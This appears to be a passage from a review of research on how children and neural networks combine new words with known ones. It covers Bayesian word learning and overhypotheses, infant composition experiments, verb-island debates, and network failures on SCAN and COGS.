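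All the categories were familiar, so some children may just have translated "fep" into a word they knew. Xu and Tenenbaum think this unlikely, partly because an earlier study had found that only about half of four-year-olds knew the word "animal".

### The dispute over timing

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) accepted the finding but doubted the explanation. People who see three Dalmatians side by side can compare them and notice fine details the dogs share, and this alone could lead people to extend the word narrowly. In everyday life, examples usually come one at a time.

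They ran three experiments with a total of 58 adults. When all three examples were shown together, people chose 48% of the other basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three, much as before. But when the three examples appeared one after another, for a second each, the result reversed, and people chose 31% after one example and 53% after three. In the last experiment, people saw six examples one after another. According to the size principle, six examples should have made them very cautious, but they chose 52% of the matches, which was not significantly different from the 40% after one.

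Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that these experiments differed in question order as well as timing. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults answered the one-example questions first, but in the experiments where Spencer and colleagues showed examples in turn, people answered the three-example questions first. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments, with 50 adults in each, to find out which change mattered. When the one-example questions came first, people extended words more narrowly after three examples than after one, whether they saw the examples together or in turn. This effect disappeared or even reversed when the three-example questions came first.

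Their explanation is that people carry examples over from one question to the next. Someone who has already seen three green peppers may treat a single green pepper as a fourth example, and so extend its name narrowly too. Spencer and colleagues' data seem to support this. In two extra experiments, they showed the examples together but asked the three-example questions first, and the gap shrank from 48% against 11% to 25% against 17% in one and 16% against 11% in the other. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) avoided the problem of order by giving different conditions to different people, 511 in all. They found the original effect whether the examples were shown together or one at a time.

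If people carry examples over, a new name should show them that a new category has started, but changing the name made no difference. Lewis and Frank can also only speculate about why the effect reversed, instead of just disappearing, when examples appeared one at a time. *Learning Words in Space and Time*, by Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, presents a rival model that does produce a reversal. It simulates groups of neurons, in which the representations of objects seen together inhibit each other and leave sharper traces. This model fitted the results of Spencer and colleagues better than the Bayesian one, which can't produce a reversal. But in those results the order of the questions changed along with the timing, so the good fit doesn't show that timing was responsible.

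On balance, the size principle still describes adults well despite the challenge. The evidence is weaker for children. The 12 experiments on timing and order tested only adults, and Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, dispute that children generalise in this way. Timing could also matter more for children, since they forget much between one hearing of a word and the next. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that this forgetting is one reason young children learn "dog" before "Dalmatian" or "animal", because those words may take several examples to learn.

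### Learning what names usually go by

Xu and Tenenbaum's model relies on priors but doesn't explain where a child would get them. The toddlers in the training experiments seem to have acquired a prior by learning just four names. They had formed what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. Their overhypothesis was that things with the same name have the same shape, which generalises from ordinary generalisations such as "zups all have this shape".

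In 2007, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum published a model of how a learner could infer an overhypothesis from examples. In the model, as Cacioli (2026) outlines it in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, each category has its own mix of shapes. The parameter β represents how common each shape is overall, and α represents how mixed the categories tend to be. Categories range from nearly uniform in shape when α is small to containing all sorts of shapes when it is large. The learner estimates α from the categories it has seen, while also learning about each category.

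The value of α determines how much one example can teach. Suppose the learner has seen a single member of a new category, with shape *s*. In a model of this form, the probability that the next member will have the same shape is

(1 + αβₛ) / (1 + α)

When α is close to zero, this probability is close to 1, so one example is enough. When α is very large, it is close to βₛ, the probability of seeing that shape anyway, so the learner has learned almost nothing from the example.

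The pairs of objects that Smith and colleagues used show how the estimate of α changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are ten equally common shapes, so that βₛ is 0.1, and that the learner considers α equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. (These figures are invented, and the real model considers a continuous range.) The two objects in a pair will match in shape 92% of the time if α is 0.1, and 18% of the time if it is 10. All four of the toddlers' pairs matched in shape, which has a probability of about 0.71 (0.92⁴) if α is 0.1, but only about 0.001 (0.18⁴) if α is 10. The learner is then more than 99% sure that α is 0.1, which means that objects with the same name usually have the same shape.

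The learner can do the same calculation for colour, with a separate α and ten equally common colours. None of the pairs matched in colour, which is 10,000 times more probable if α is 10. When the learner then sees a new object called a "veet", it gives a 92% chance that the next veet will have the same shape and only an 18% chance that it will have the same colour. It can generalise from one veet because it has already learned from zups and other things that objects with the same name usually have the same shape.

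The model also explains why the toddlers learned no general rule when two names went with a colour and two with a texture, since no single property was consistent across the four categories. Cacioli ran the model on artificial texts with a similar contrast. When every noun went with a particular shape, the model's estimate of α was 0.005. When the consistent property varied from noun to noun, the estimate was 0.78. (Small transformers trained on the same texts remained at chance with new nouns.)

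It is less clear how the model would explain the toddlers who never heard any names. They saw the same four pairs and learned what shape each pair had, so they had all the evidence they needed to conclude that things in the same category share a shape. Yet they didn't apply this to new names. Children may learn separate overhypotheses about things with names and things that merely go together. If so, they would also need to hear names to learn which feature determines a name. The model can't explain how a child's brain would do any of this, because it only describes what a learner should conclude from the evidence.

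## When can children combine a new word with words they know?

Familiar phrases are poor tests of whether children can combine words, because a child may have learned the whole phrase as a single unit. In an example from Central European University's *Creativity starts in the cradle*, a parent says "brown bear" whenever a certain page of a picture book comes up, and the child who points to the bear may not know what "brown" means. Babies of 11 to 12 months already process whole phrases such as "clap your hands", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Infants' language more advanced than first words*.

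Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a word, teaching it with a few nouns, and then testing it with a different noun, one the child has never heard with it.

### Two ducks

Pomiechowska, Bródy and colleagues (2024), in *Early-emerging combinatorial thought*, tested this with sixty 12-month-olds across three eye-tracking experiments. Children this age understand only a handful of words and cannot yet speak. The infants first learned invented words for "one" and "two". A hand pointed to a single car as a voice said "Look, mize car!", then to a pair of cars as the voice said "Look, padu car!" After a few rounds with familiar things such as cars and apples, the infants saw a single dog and a pair of dogs, without the hand pointing to either. They looked at the single dog when they heard "mize dog" and at the pair when they heard "padu dog".

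The infants could have done this without combining words. "Padu" alone gives the answer when every picture shows dogs, and "duck" alone would be enough to choose between two ducks and two balls. The main test therefore used four pictures, showing one duck, two ducks, one ball and two balls. An infant who hears "padu duck" and uses only one of the words has two equally good pictures to look at, so only an infant who uses both words has a reason to settle on the two ducks. The infants looked more at the set that the phrase named, and they didn't look more at the other three.

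An infant might still use both words without combining them, by looking for a picture that contains a duck and also contains two things. So some displays included a duck next to a ball, which meets both requirements but isn't two ducks. The infants again turned to the two ducks, which suggests they understood that "padu" applies to whatever the next word names. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because two ducks also match "duck" better than a duck and a ball do.

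These infants were younger than the 18-month-olds who couldn't reliably guess a new word's meaning by elimination, but they didn't have to guess because the hand had shown them which set each word went with.

### Applying a function

Dautriche and Chemla (2025), in *Evidence for compositional abilities in one-year-old infants*, argue that composition can appear this early because it is simpler than it looks. They propose that it often consists of a single operation, function application, in which a function *f* takes an input *x* and gives an output *f*(*x*). Doubling, for example, takes 3 and gives 6. "Padu" would be a function that takes a kind of thing and gives pairs of it, so padu(duck) is a pair of ducks. "Skip backwards twice" would be twice(backwards(skip)), where the output of "backwards" becomes the input of "twice".

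This definition doesn't require words, so infants might apply functions before they can follow sentences. Dautriche and Chemla report that infants could work out physical transformations in their heads at 10 months, combine a facial expression with the object it was about at 12 months, and understand simple sentences with a noun and a verb at 14 months. A facial expression can act as a function if, for example, a disapproving look at a toy means "not that one".

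The ages fit the idea that thought comes before language, but each is only the age at which infants passed a particular test. The infants who understood "padu duck" were also 12 months old, so the gap between thought and language may be small. In a 2026 lecture, *The development of compositionality in language and thought*, Dautriche left open how the two influence each other as they develop.

Slightly older infants can combine two functions they have only just learned. In *Function composition in human infants* (2024), Pomiechowska, Teglas and Kovacs showed 48 fifteen-month-olds a tool with two handles. One handle turned the object inside into a different kind of object, and the other duplicated it. After seeing what each handle did, the infants saw someone work both at once. They showed surprise when the result didn't match the two changes combined.

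Nine-month-olds failed a similar test. Piantadosi, Palmeri and Aslin (2018), in *Limits on composition of conceptual operations in 9-month-olds*, showed infants two separate events in which an object went out of sight and one of its features changed. The infants then saw an event that combined the two changes, but they didn't seem to expect the combined result. In a second experiment, they could keep track of both changes when they didn't have to combine them. Piantadosi and colleagues think infants have difficulty updating their idea of a hidden object more than once. Dautriche and Chemla report that infants only a month older, at 10 months, succeeded, so differences between the tasks may matter more than age.

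### A car behind two screens

The test for nine-month-olds grew out of an experiment with preschoolers. In *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, Piantadosi and Aslin (2016) gave 21 children aged about three and a half to four and a half a touchscreen game. A car appeared with either dots or stars on it, in red or blue. It drove behind a screen that hid its design, then jiggled to show that something was happening. Each screen had a picture of its effect. For example, a red screen turned the design red, and a screen with stars turned dots into stars. The child then chose which of the four possible designs the car would have when the screen lifted. Children practised with single screens until they got five out of six right.

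After that, the car sometimes drove behind two screens in a row. The children had no practice with pairs, and these screens never lifted, so the children couldn't learn from the results. They were right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and only slightly less often than with single screens.

The children can't have been attending to just one of the screens. When one screen changed the colour and the other changed the pattern, a child who applied only one change would always be wrong, but the children were right 50% of the time when the colour changed first and 55% when the pattern did. They also did better than their scores on single screens would predict. If a child applies each change correctly half the time, and the errors are independent, both will be correct only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The children may have known what the screens did but not paid attention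 on every turn.

The children did no better than chance when both screens changed the same feature. For example, a red car that passes a blue screen and then a red one turns blue, then red again, so it ends up as it started. A child who forgot which screen came first would still get the dots or stars right and would choose correctly half the time, but the children did worse than that. Piantadosi and Aslin suggest that the car's new colour takes time to store in memory, and that a second change of colour too soon disrupts this. The children's errors fit this explanation, since their wrong answers were more likely to include the later screen's change than the earlier one's.

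Piantadosi and Aslin also consider an explanation without composition, in which children treat each screen as a limit on the possible answers. A red screen would mean that the answer is red, a screen with stars would mean that it has stars, and only one design would satisfy both. Piantadosi and Aslin therefore describe their evidence as suggestive, not definitive.

### When the order matters

Although Piantadosi is a co-author, *The Development of Conceptual Compositionality in Children* (Alderete, Cao and colleagues, 2024) takes this objection further. A red screen followed by a screen with stars gives the same result as the reverse order. A child can therefore add the two features together, and doesn't need to remember them because the screens display both. In true composition, *g*(*f*(*x*)), the second function works on the output of the first, so changing the order can change the result.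 In the car game, order mattered only when both screens changed the same feature, and those were the cases the children failed.

Alderete and colleagues designed a game in which the order of two actions always changed the result. Earl the robot turned the last object on a card pink, and Wally the wizard swapped the card's two objects. If the card showed a snake and then a pentagon, and Earl went first, the pentagon turned pink and then moved to the front. If Wally went first, the pentagon moved to the front and the snake turned pink. Forty children aged six to nine learned what each character did, then chose which of the two outcomes would result when Earl acted first and Wally second. Children older than seven and a half were right 75% of the time, while younger children were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

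Alderete and colleagues divided the group in half at age seven and a half, so that age isn't a measured milestone. The younger children may also never have learned Wally's power. When the experimenters tested that power on its own, one of the two answers was the original card, so a child could pass by choosing the card that looked different. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that keeping track of two objects and two powers may overload a young child's memory.

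Children do better when there is less to remember. In *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings*, Ciccione, Lubineau and colleagues (2025) gave about 80 five- and six-year-olds the beginning of a line and asked them to continue it. The children could see the beginning throughout, so they didn't have to remember it. Some lines combined two patterns, such as a zigzag whose swings got bigger. Nearly half of the children continued both patterns without any training.

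In *Compositionality in Chinese Characters* (2024), Tang, Liu and Xu taught English-speaking children aged five to eight that characters about water share a certain part. When that part moved from the left of the character to the right, even the five-year-olds chose the right new character 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This shows that they could recognise the part in a new position, but the task did not require them to combine its meaning with anything else.

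In *Compositional Thought Before Compositional Language*, the most direct test of order in infants, Zhu, Bergelson and Snedeker (2026) showed 9- to 11-month-olds two actions: a push that moved an object to the other side and a smash that broke whatever was on the smasher's side. The infants then watched both actions happen to a hidden object that started out of the smasher's reach. The object should end up broken if the push came first and intact if the smash came first.

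Infants look longer at things they don't expect. When the smash came first, the object should have stayed intact, and 24 infants looked longer at a broken object than at an intact one. When the push came first, 39 infants showed no reliable difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude from this difference that infants expect different results from different orders, and therefore that compositional thought doesn't depend on learning a language. But they also point out that an infant can get the smash-first case right by ignoring the smash, which changed nothing. Only the push-first case requires remembering the result of one action while working out the next, and the infants didn't pass it. Adults were also slower in the push-first case.

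### Second green balls and tall pimwits

The meaning of a phrase can also depend on the order in which its words are combined. In a row of four balls coloured blue, green, green and blue, "the second green ball" is the third ball, because "second" counts only the green ones. Alderete and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Edward Matthei in which children aged three to six often chose the second ball in the row. They had treated "second" and "green" as separate requirements, and that ball met both. Two years later, Henry Hamburger and Stephen Crain found that four- to six-year-olds could do the task if they kept their eyes closed during the instruction, which stopped them from acting on "second" before they had heard "green ball". This is strong evidence that children can combine words in the right order before they are seven.

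All the words in that phrase are familiar, but preschoolers can do something similar with a new noun. Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, showed four-year-olds nine invented objects called pimwits, from one to nine inches high, and asked for the tall ones and the short ones. When the experimenters added four taller or shorter pimwits, the children changed which ones they called tall or short. "Tall" has no fixed height, so a child can't find the tall pimwits by looking for tall things and pimwits separately. The children had to judge what was tall for a pimwit, a kind of object they had only just learned about.

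The results of an experiment with a new number word are even harder to explain by matching words one at a time. *Origins of numbers* (Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione, 2025) describes how children aged four to six learned "gobi", meaning three, only from phrases such as "one gobi house" paired with the corresponding set. They then immediately took "two gobi" to mean six. Six things are neither two things nor three things, so a child who checked each word separately would reject the right answer. The children must have treated the group of three as a unit and doubled it.

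### Using a new word in speech

In the studies so far, children only had to look, point or choose. Speaking is harder because they have to build the phrase themselves. The classic test of whether children can do this with a new word uses word endings. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children aged four to seven a drawing of a birdlike creature and said, "This is a wug." She then showed them two and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ..." About nine in ten said "wugs". They had never heard that word, so they must have added the ending to "wug" themselves.

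The children did worse with some other words. Only about a third could form "tasses" from "tass", although about nine in ten could say "glasses". Many had evidently learned "glasses" as a separate word, or had a rule that covered "wug" but not "tass". So even a child with a productive rule may apply it to fewer words than an adult would.

Berko's children had been talking for years, but Tomasello, Akhtar and colleagues (1997), in *Differential productivity in young children's use of nouns and verbs*, studied ten children aged between 18 and 23 months who were just beginning to combine words. Over several sessions, experimenters taught each child two new nouns and two new verbs, using them in very simple phrases so that the children had little to copy. The children combined the new nouns freely with words they already knew, but hardly ever did so with the new verbs. Several also added a plural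 ending to a new noun, while none put a new verb into the past tense. Shyness about using new words can't by itself explain why they rarely combined the verbs, since they used the new nouns freely.

A noun seems to fit easily into phrases a child already has. A toddler who says "allgone milk" and "allgone juice" may have learned a pattern, "allgone" plus a thing, and can put any new name into it. A verb requires more, because the child has to know how to express who does what to whom. *Twenty-five-month-old children do not have a grammatical category of verb* (1993) reports that slightly older children almost always put a new verb's doer or object in the right place if they had heard where it goes in the sentence, but did no better than chance if they hadn't. They didn't seem to carry over what they knew from other verbs.

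### General rules or one verb at a time

Michael Tomasello explained these results with his Verb Island hypothesis, which holds that each verb starts out with its own small grammar. A child may know that the kisser comes before "kiss" and the pusher before "push", without knowing that the doer generally comes before the verb. *The item-based nature of children's early syntactic development* argues that most early language consists of patterns tied to particular words, and that children build general rules from them slowly and piecemeal. Tomasello accepts that a phrase like "allgone sticky", which a child is unlikely to have heard from an adult, is convincing evidence of some abstract knowledge, so the dispute is over how general that knowledge is.

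Psychologists who believe that children learn general rules early mainly cite what toddlers understand as evidence. If children had to learn the word order for each verb separately, they shouldn't be able to tell who is doing what in a sentence with a verb they have never heard. *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension* describes four experiments by Yael Gertner and colleagues with children of 21 and 25 months. The children saw two videos of unfamiliar actions, with the roles reversed, and heard a sentence such as "The boy is gorping the girl". They looked more at the video in which the boy acted on the girl, and did so within the first two seconds of the first trial. Children of 21 months can say very few verbs, so the younger group had few word-by-word patterns to generalise from.

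A child could pass this test just by assuming that whoever comes first in the sentence is the doer. Mandarin allows a test of this because its speakers can put the person or thing acted on first. In *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants*, 17.5-month-olds heard invented verbs in three word orders, including this one. They looked at the correct video even with this order, which the assumption can't easily explain. They had not yet started to produce two-word phrases.

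Massari and colleagues (2026), in *He really dased the cat to the boy*, ruled out another possibility, that 30-month-olds just count the nouns and look for an event with that many participants. Some toddlers heard an invented verb in sentences like the one in the title, while others heard it with two objects joined by "and", as in "dased the cat and the boy". Both kinds of sentence mention three participants, but toddlers who had heard the sentences with "to" looked more at an event in which someone transferred something.

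These experiments are good evidence that two-year-olds know something general about verbs. The evidence for younger children is less clear. Northern Virginia Community College's linguistics textbook describes 15-month-olds who looked at the correct video when a sentence distinguished a child chasing a woman from a woman chasing a child, but this could be another case of taking the first noun as the doer. The description of a research project led by Dautriche, which the Paris university ENS-PSL lists for master's students, says that the evidence on infants' understanding of combined words is limited and hard to interpret. It says many successes in the second year could come from simple word-order strategies, statistical associations between words, or matching a whole phrase to a whole situation.

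The conflict between speech and understanding also doesn't depend on the particular verbs. Naigles (2002) contrasts infants, who readily pick up abstract patterns from sequences of sounds, with toddlers, whose speech shows little evidence of general patterns. Abbot-Smith and colleagues (2001) point out that young two-year-olds seem to know the general word order when experimenters measure where they look, but are almost as conservative when they act out a sentence with toys as they are in their speech.

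Abbot-Smith and colleagues suggest that children form general patterns gradually. A weak pattern might be enough to guide which of two videos a child looks at, but not enough to plan an action or build a sentence. As support, they cite a 1999 study in which Nameera Akhtar taught children new verbs in odd word orders to see whether the children would copy those orders. The children sometimes copied the odd order and sometimes corrected it to normal English order. When they copied it, they always used nouns, but about half of their corrections contained pronouns. Familiar frames such as "he's ... it" may therefore help a child fit a new verb into a general pattern before the pattern is strong enough to work with any noun.

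## Why do ordinarily trained networks fail to combine a new word?

Networks can be tested in much the same way as children, by teaching them a word on its own and then requiring them to use it in a phrase. The best-known version of this test, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), uses SCAN, an invented language whose commands a network must translate into sequences of actions. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, "opposite" adds a second turn, and "around" repeats the turn and the action four times.

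In the "add jump" test, the network trains on all the commands that use other actions, such as walking and running, but on "jump" only by itself. It must then carry out phrases that contain "jump".

| Set | Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | jump | JUMP |
| Training | walk | WALK |
| Training | walk twice | WALK WALK |
| Training | look opposite left | LTURN LTURN LOOK |
| Training | run around right | RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN RTURN RUN |
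| Test | jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| Test | jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| Test | jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and condense it into a list of numbers. A second network then turns that list into actions. When the commands were split at random, with 80% used for training and the rest for testing, the best design got 99.8% of the new commands right. A similar network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. But on the "add jump" test, the best of 180 designs got only 1.2% right. Lack of practice with the word wasn't the reason, since "jump" on its own made up about a tenth of all training rounds.

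Transformers replaced recurrent networks in most uses, but they fail this test too. In 2023 Lake and Baroni gave these error rates for a standard transformer:

| Test | What is new | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the particular commands | 0.00% |
| Add jump | "Jump" in any phrase | 99.27% |
| Around right | "Around" together with "right" | 51.13% |
| Opposite right | "Opposite" together with "right" | 100.00% |

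The last two tests contain no new words. The network was trained on "opposite left" and on "right" in other phrases, yet it never gets "opposite right" correct.

### What training rewards

Training changes a network's weights so as to reduce a number called the loss. For SCAN, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is a training command, *y* is the correct sequence of actions, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to that sequence. The sum runs over all the training commands, so the loss is small when the network gives every correct answer a high probability.

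A word's embedding also consists of weights that training adjusts. The embedding of "walk" affects the loss for thousands of commands, so it has to work with "twice", "left", "around" and the other words it appears with. The embeddings of "run" and "look" have to work in the same phrases, and all three end up similar. The embedding of "jump" affects the loss for only one command. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) counts 13,204 different commands in the training set, and the other 13,203 don't change the embedding of "jump". It can be any list of numbers that makes the network output JUMP and stop, because the loss doesn't reward similarity to "walk".

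The output side has a similar problem. JUMP is the correct action in one training command and a wrong one in all the others. At each step, the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so training the network to answer "walk twice" with WALK WALK also lowers the probability of JUMP whenever "twice" is present. The network is therefore unlikely to answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP.

This is how a network can fit all its training data and still be wrong on the test. Compare two rules for "twice":

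- Do the action, then do it again.
- Do the action again if it is any action except jumping. If it is jumping, do it once.

Both rules give the right answer to every training command, so the loss is the same for both, even though the second rule looks absurd. Which rule the trained network resembles depends on its design and starting weights, among other things. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly complained that nothing about networks as such makes them systematic.

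Lake and Baroni's measurements fit this account. They compared the vectors (lists of numbers) their network computed for different commands, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) gives the same explanation, that the network can't apply what it has learned about known verbs to a new verb because the new verb's embedding isn't similar to theirs.

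Networks did much better on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump". The best one got 90.3% right, although "turn left" had also appeared only on its own in training. The difference is that the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had been trained to produce it in sequences. Patel and colleagues confirmed that this matters by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK. A transformer then got nearly everything right, even though "jump" still occurred only once.

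Even networks that did well with "turn left" made systematic errors. In one typical run, a network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". So a score of 90% doesn't mean that a network has learned a rule and just makes occasional mistakes.

### More verbs

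SCAN gives a network only three other verbs that behave like "jump". Patel and colleagues added more, such as "swim" and "clap", which followed the same grammar. They did not enlarge the training set, and "jump" still appeared only once, by itself. As the number of verbs grew, ordinary transformers and recurrent networks improved until they were nearly perfect. In a harder version with 100 practised verbs and ten that appeared only in isolation, the best transformer got 94.5% right.

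The embedding of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which Patel and colleagues suggest is why the network applied the same rules to it. This resembles the overhypotheses that children form about names. A hundred verbs are much stronger evidence than three that all such words combine in the same way. The extra verbs helped only if enough of them appeared in several phrases. When most appeared in just one, the networks did badly again.

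Larger networks tended to do worse on these small training sets, probably because they could memorise every command. A network could also lose a rule it had learned. Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN commands. The network failed with "jump" as before if this second round of training could change all the weights, but was nearly perfect if it could change only the embeddings and the output layer.

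These experiments show that ordinary networks can combine a new word, but they need far more varied evidence than SCAN provides. Lake and Baroni also gave their network more evidence about "jump" itself. After training on eight different phrases with "jump", it got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. A person who understood "jump twice" and "jump left" would be unlikely to need thirty more examples.

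### New words and new sentence structures

Lake and Baroni found the same weakness outside the toy language SCAN, in a small network that translated English into French. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to its training data 1,000 times, with the translation "je suis daxiste". The network then translated eight similar sentences and got only "he is daxy" right. It got all eight right when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in the training data.

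*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) introduced a larger test made of English sentences. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical formula that represents its meaning. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula records that there is a hedgehog, a cake and an act of eating, and which of the two did the eating. A word like "hedgehog" might occur only once in training, as the subject of a sentence, and then appear as the object in a test sentence such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". COGS covers 21 kinds of difference between training and test sentences, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Kim and Linzen's networks got 96–99% right on ordinary new sentences but only 16–35% on the sentences that tested these differences.

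Those averages combine two different results. Most of the gaps require putting a new word into a known structure, as with "hedgehog". Later transformers do this well, and one that Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 had an error rate of only 6.08%. The remaining three kinds of gap require a new structure made of known parts. In one, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" is always the object of the sentence in training but is the subject in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training. Kim and Linzen's networks got almost none of these three kinds right. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the network stopped too early. Even Lake and Baroni's meta-learned network from 2023 got every sentence with a new structure wrong.

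Transformers have an error rate of 6% with new words in COGS and 99% in SCAN. Patel and colleagues point out that COGS provides 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names that show how the new words can be used, whereas SCAN provides only three verbs. When they removed some of these familiar words from COGS, scores fell.

The good scores may also require less ability than they seem to. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that handling new words in COGS amounts to filling fixed templates, such as "The baby liked the ___". That seems fair, but it doesn't make the ability trivial, since a toddler who says "allgone" before every new noun may be doing the same thing.

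### Remedies before 2025

Researchers tried several ways to improve these results, including data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by recombining pieces of existing ones. For instance, if "jump" and "walk" both occur alone, a program can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice". This raises scores, but Patel and colleagues object that the network has then practised what the test was supposed to measure.

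Another approach was to build the missing structure into the network. In a 2020 design by Jonathan Gordon and colleagues, swapping two verbs in a command automatically swaps the corresponding actions in the answer, so whatever the network learns about "walk" also holds for "jump". Kim and Linzen note that this design solved all the SCAN tests with isolated words. But its designers had to decide in advance which words were interchangeable, whereas a child has to work that out.

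A third remedy changed the input instead of the weights. In least-to-most prompting, introduced in 2022, a large language model gets a few worked examples of how to split a long command into short ones. It then solves the short ones in order, using each answer in the next step. This worked for nearly all SCAN commands, including long ones. However, the people who wrote the examples supplied the method of splitting, so the success is partly due to them.

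### Are the tests fair?

Anyone who speaks English knows what "jump twice" means, but a network that starts with random weights has no basis for treating "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the test may be too opaque for this reason. In SCAN, "jump left" means a turn followed by a jump, but "turn left" means just a turn. So the training data show that action words don't all combine in the same way, but they don't show which group "jump" belongs to.

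English has similar exceptions. COGS tests whether a network that has learned "Jane shipped the cake to John" can understand "Jane shipped John the cake". Kim and Linzen point out that "donate" can't be used this way, since nobody says "Emma donated the museum the book". They left such verbs out, so COGS doesn't test whether a network avoids generalising where English doesn't allow it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the point more generally. It considers a network trained on six of eight possible combinations of inputs. Fitting those six perfectly doesn't by itself determine the answers to the other two. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing compositional generalization, which concern the training data, the network's design and the way training simplifies what the network learns.

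The objection holds for "add jump" as Lake and Baroni first ran it. A network's failure there doesn't show that it is less intelligent than a child, because a child learning a new verb already knows hundreds of words. But the objection can't explain why eight phrases with "jump" helped so little, or why networks do so badly with the nested sentences in COGS, which repeat a pattern the networks were already trained on.

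Scores can also depend on details that have little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental features of the formulas in COGS that strongly affect results. Kim and Linzen had already checked one possible cause of errors, the numbers that link each part of the formula to a position in the sentence. Wrong numbers alone accounted for only 0.5% of the errors on nested sentences. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed SCAN, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. Networks that did well in one direction didn't necessarily do well in the other, which suggests that some had found a way to pass SCAN without learning its rules.

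In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue the opposite, that the tests are too easy because they leave out much of what makes combination difficult. The parts of a SCAN command hardly affect one another, the command already lists the actions to perform, and many researchers test only whether a network can handle longer sequences. They designed a puzzle without these simplifications. A network is given two grids of digits and must find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns one into the other. Later moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones.

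Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million puzzles. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles, 55.3% of those designed to make the moves interact, and 15.8% of the hardest third. It did worse on the designed puzzles even when they were no longer than those in training, so length can't fully explain the drop. When they reduced the interactions, or gave the network all the moves except the last, the scores returned to about the ordinary level. The networks were small, though, with at most 88 million weights, and the puzzle tests the ability to search for a plan as well as to combine known moves. Understanding "skip backwards" requires much less searching.

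### Larger networks and more varied data

Evidence since 2025 has increasingly suggested that variety in the training data matters. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained simple networks on mathematical tasks, each combining a few components from a larger set, and tested them on new combinations. With enough training tasks and units, the networks performed nearly perfectly on these tests. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Unlike in Patel and colleagues' experiments with small training sets, larger networks did better, presumably because there were too many combinations to memorise.

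But size and quantity helped only if the training tasks covered the components properly. For tasks of this kind, every group of components must sometimes appear with components outside it. "Jump" in SCAN fails this condition, as does any word a person hears for the first time. Patel and colleagues' networks got around the problem because they could learn how such a word behaves from many other verbs. Similarly, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that generalisation in image tasks depends on how diverse the training combinations are, and that adding more data isn't enough.

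Large language models train on far more varied text than any of these networks, and that text contains "jump" in many phrases, so "add jump" no longer tests a new word. Other parts of the old tests remain difficult for some of these models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) further trained two pretrained models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on SCAN and COGS. The table compares these two models with the best recurrent networks from 2017. In the "longer sequences" test, a network trains on commands that take up to 22 actions and must then carry out commands that take 24 to 48.

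| Test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 20.8% | 11.9% | 18.4% |
| COGS | – | 81.1% | 82.1% |

The comparison slightly favours the recurrent networks, because Lake and Baroni picked the best of 180 designs for each test. Even so, pretraining on vast amounts of text gave no advantage on either SCAN test. When the models made mistakes, they often reproduced combinations that were common in training. Fu and Liu then tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for its whole answer instead of correcting each piece of it. This raised the scores for longer sequences to about 23% for both models and made smaller differences elsewhere. It mostly improved a model's first answer. When the models could try many times, those without reinforcement learning did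 about as well, so they could often already produce the right answer.

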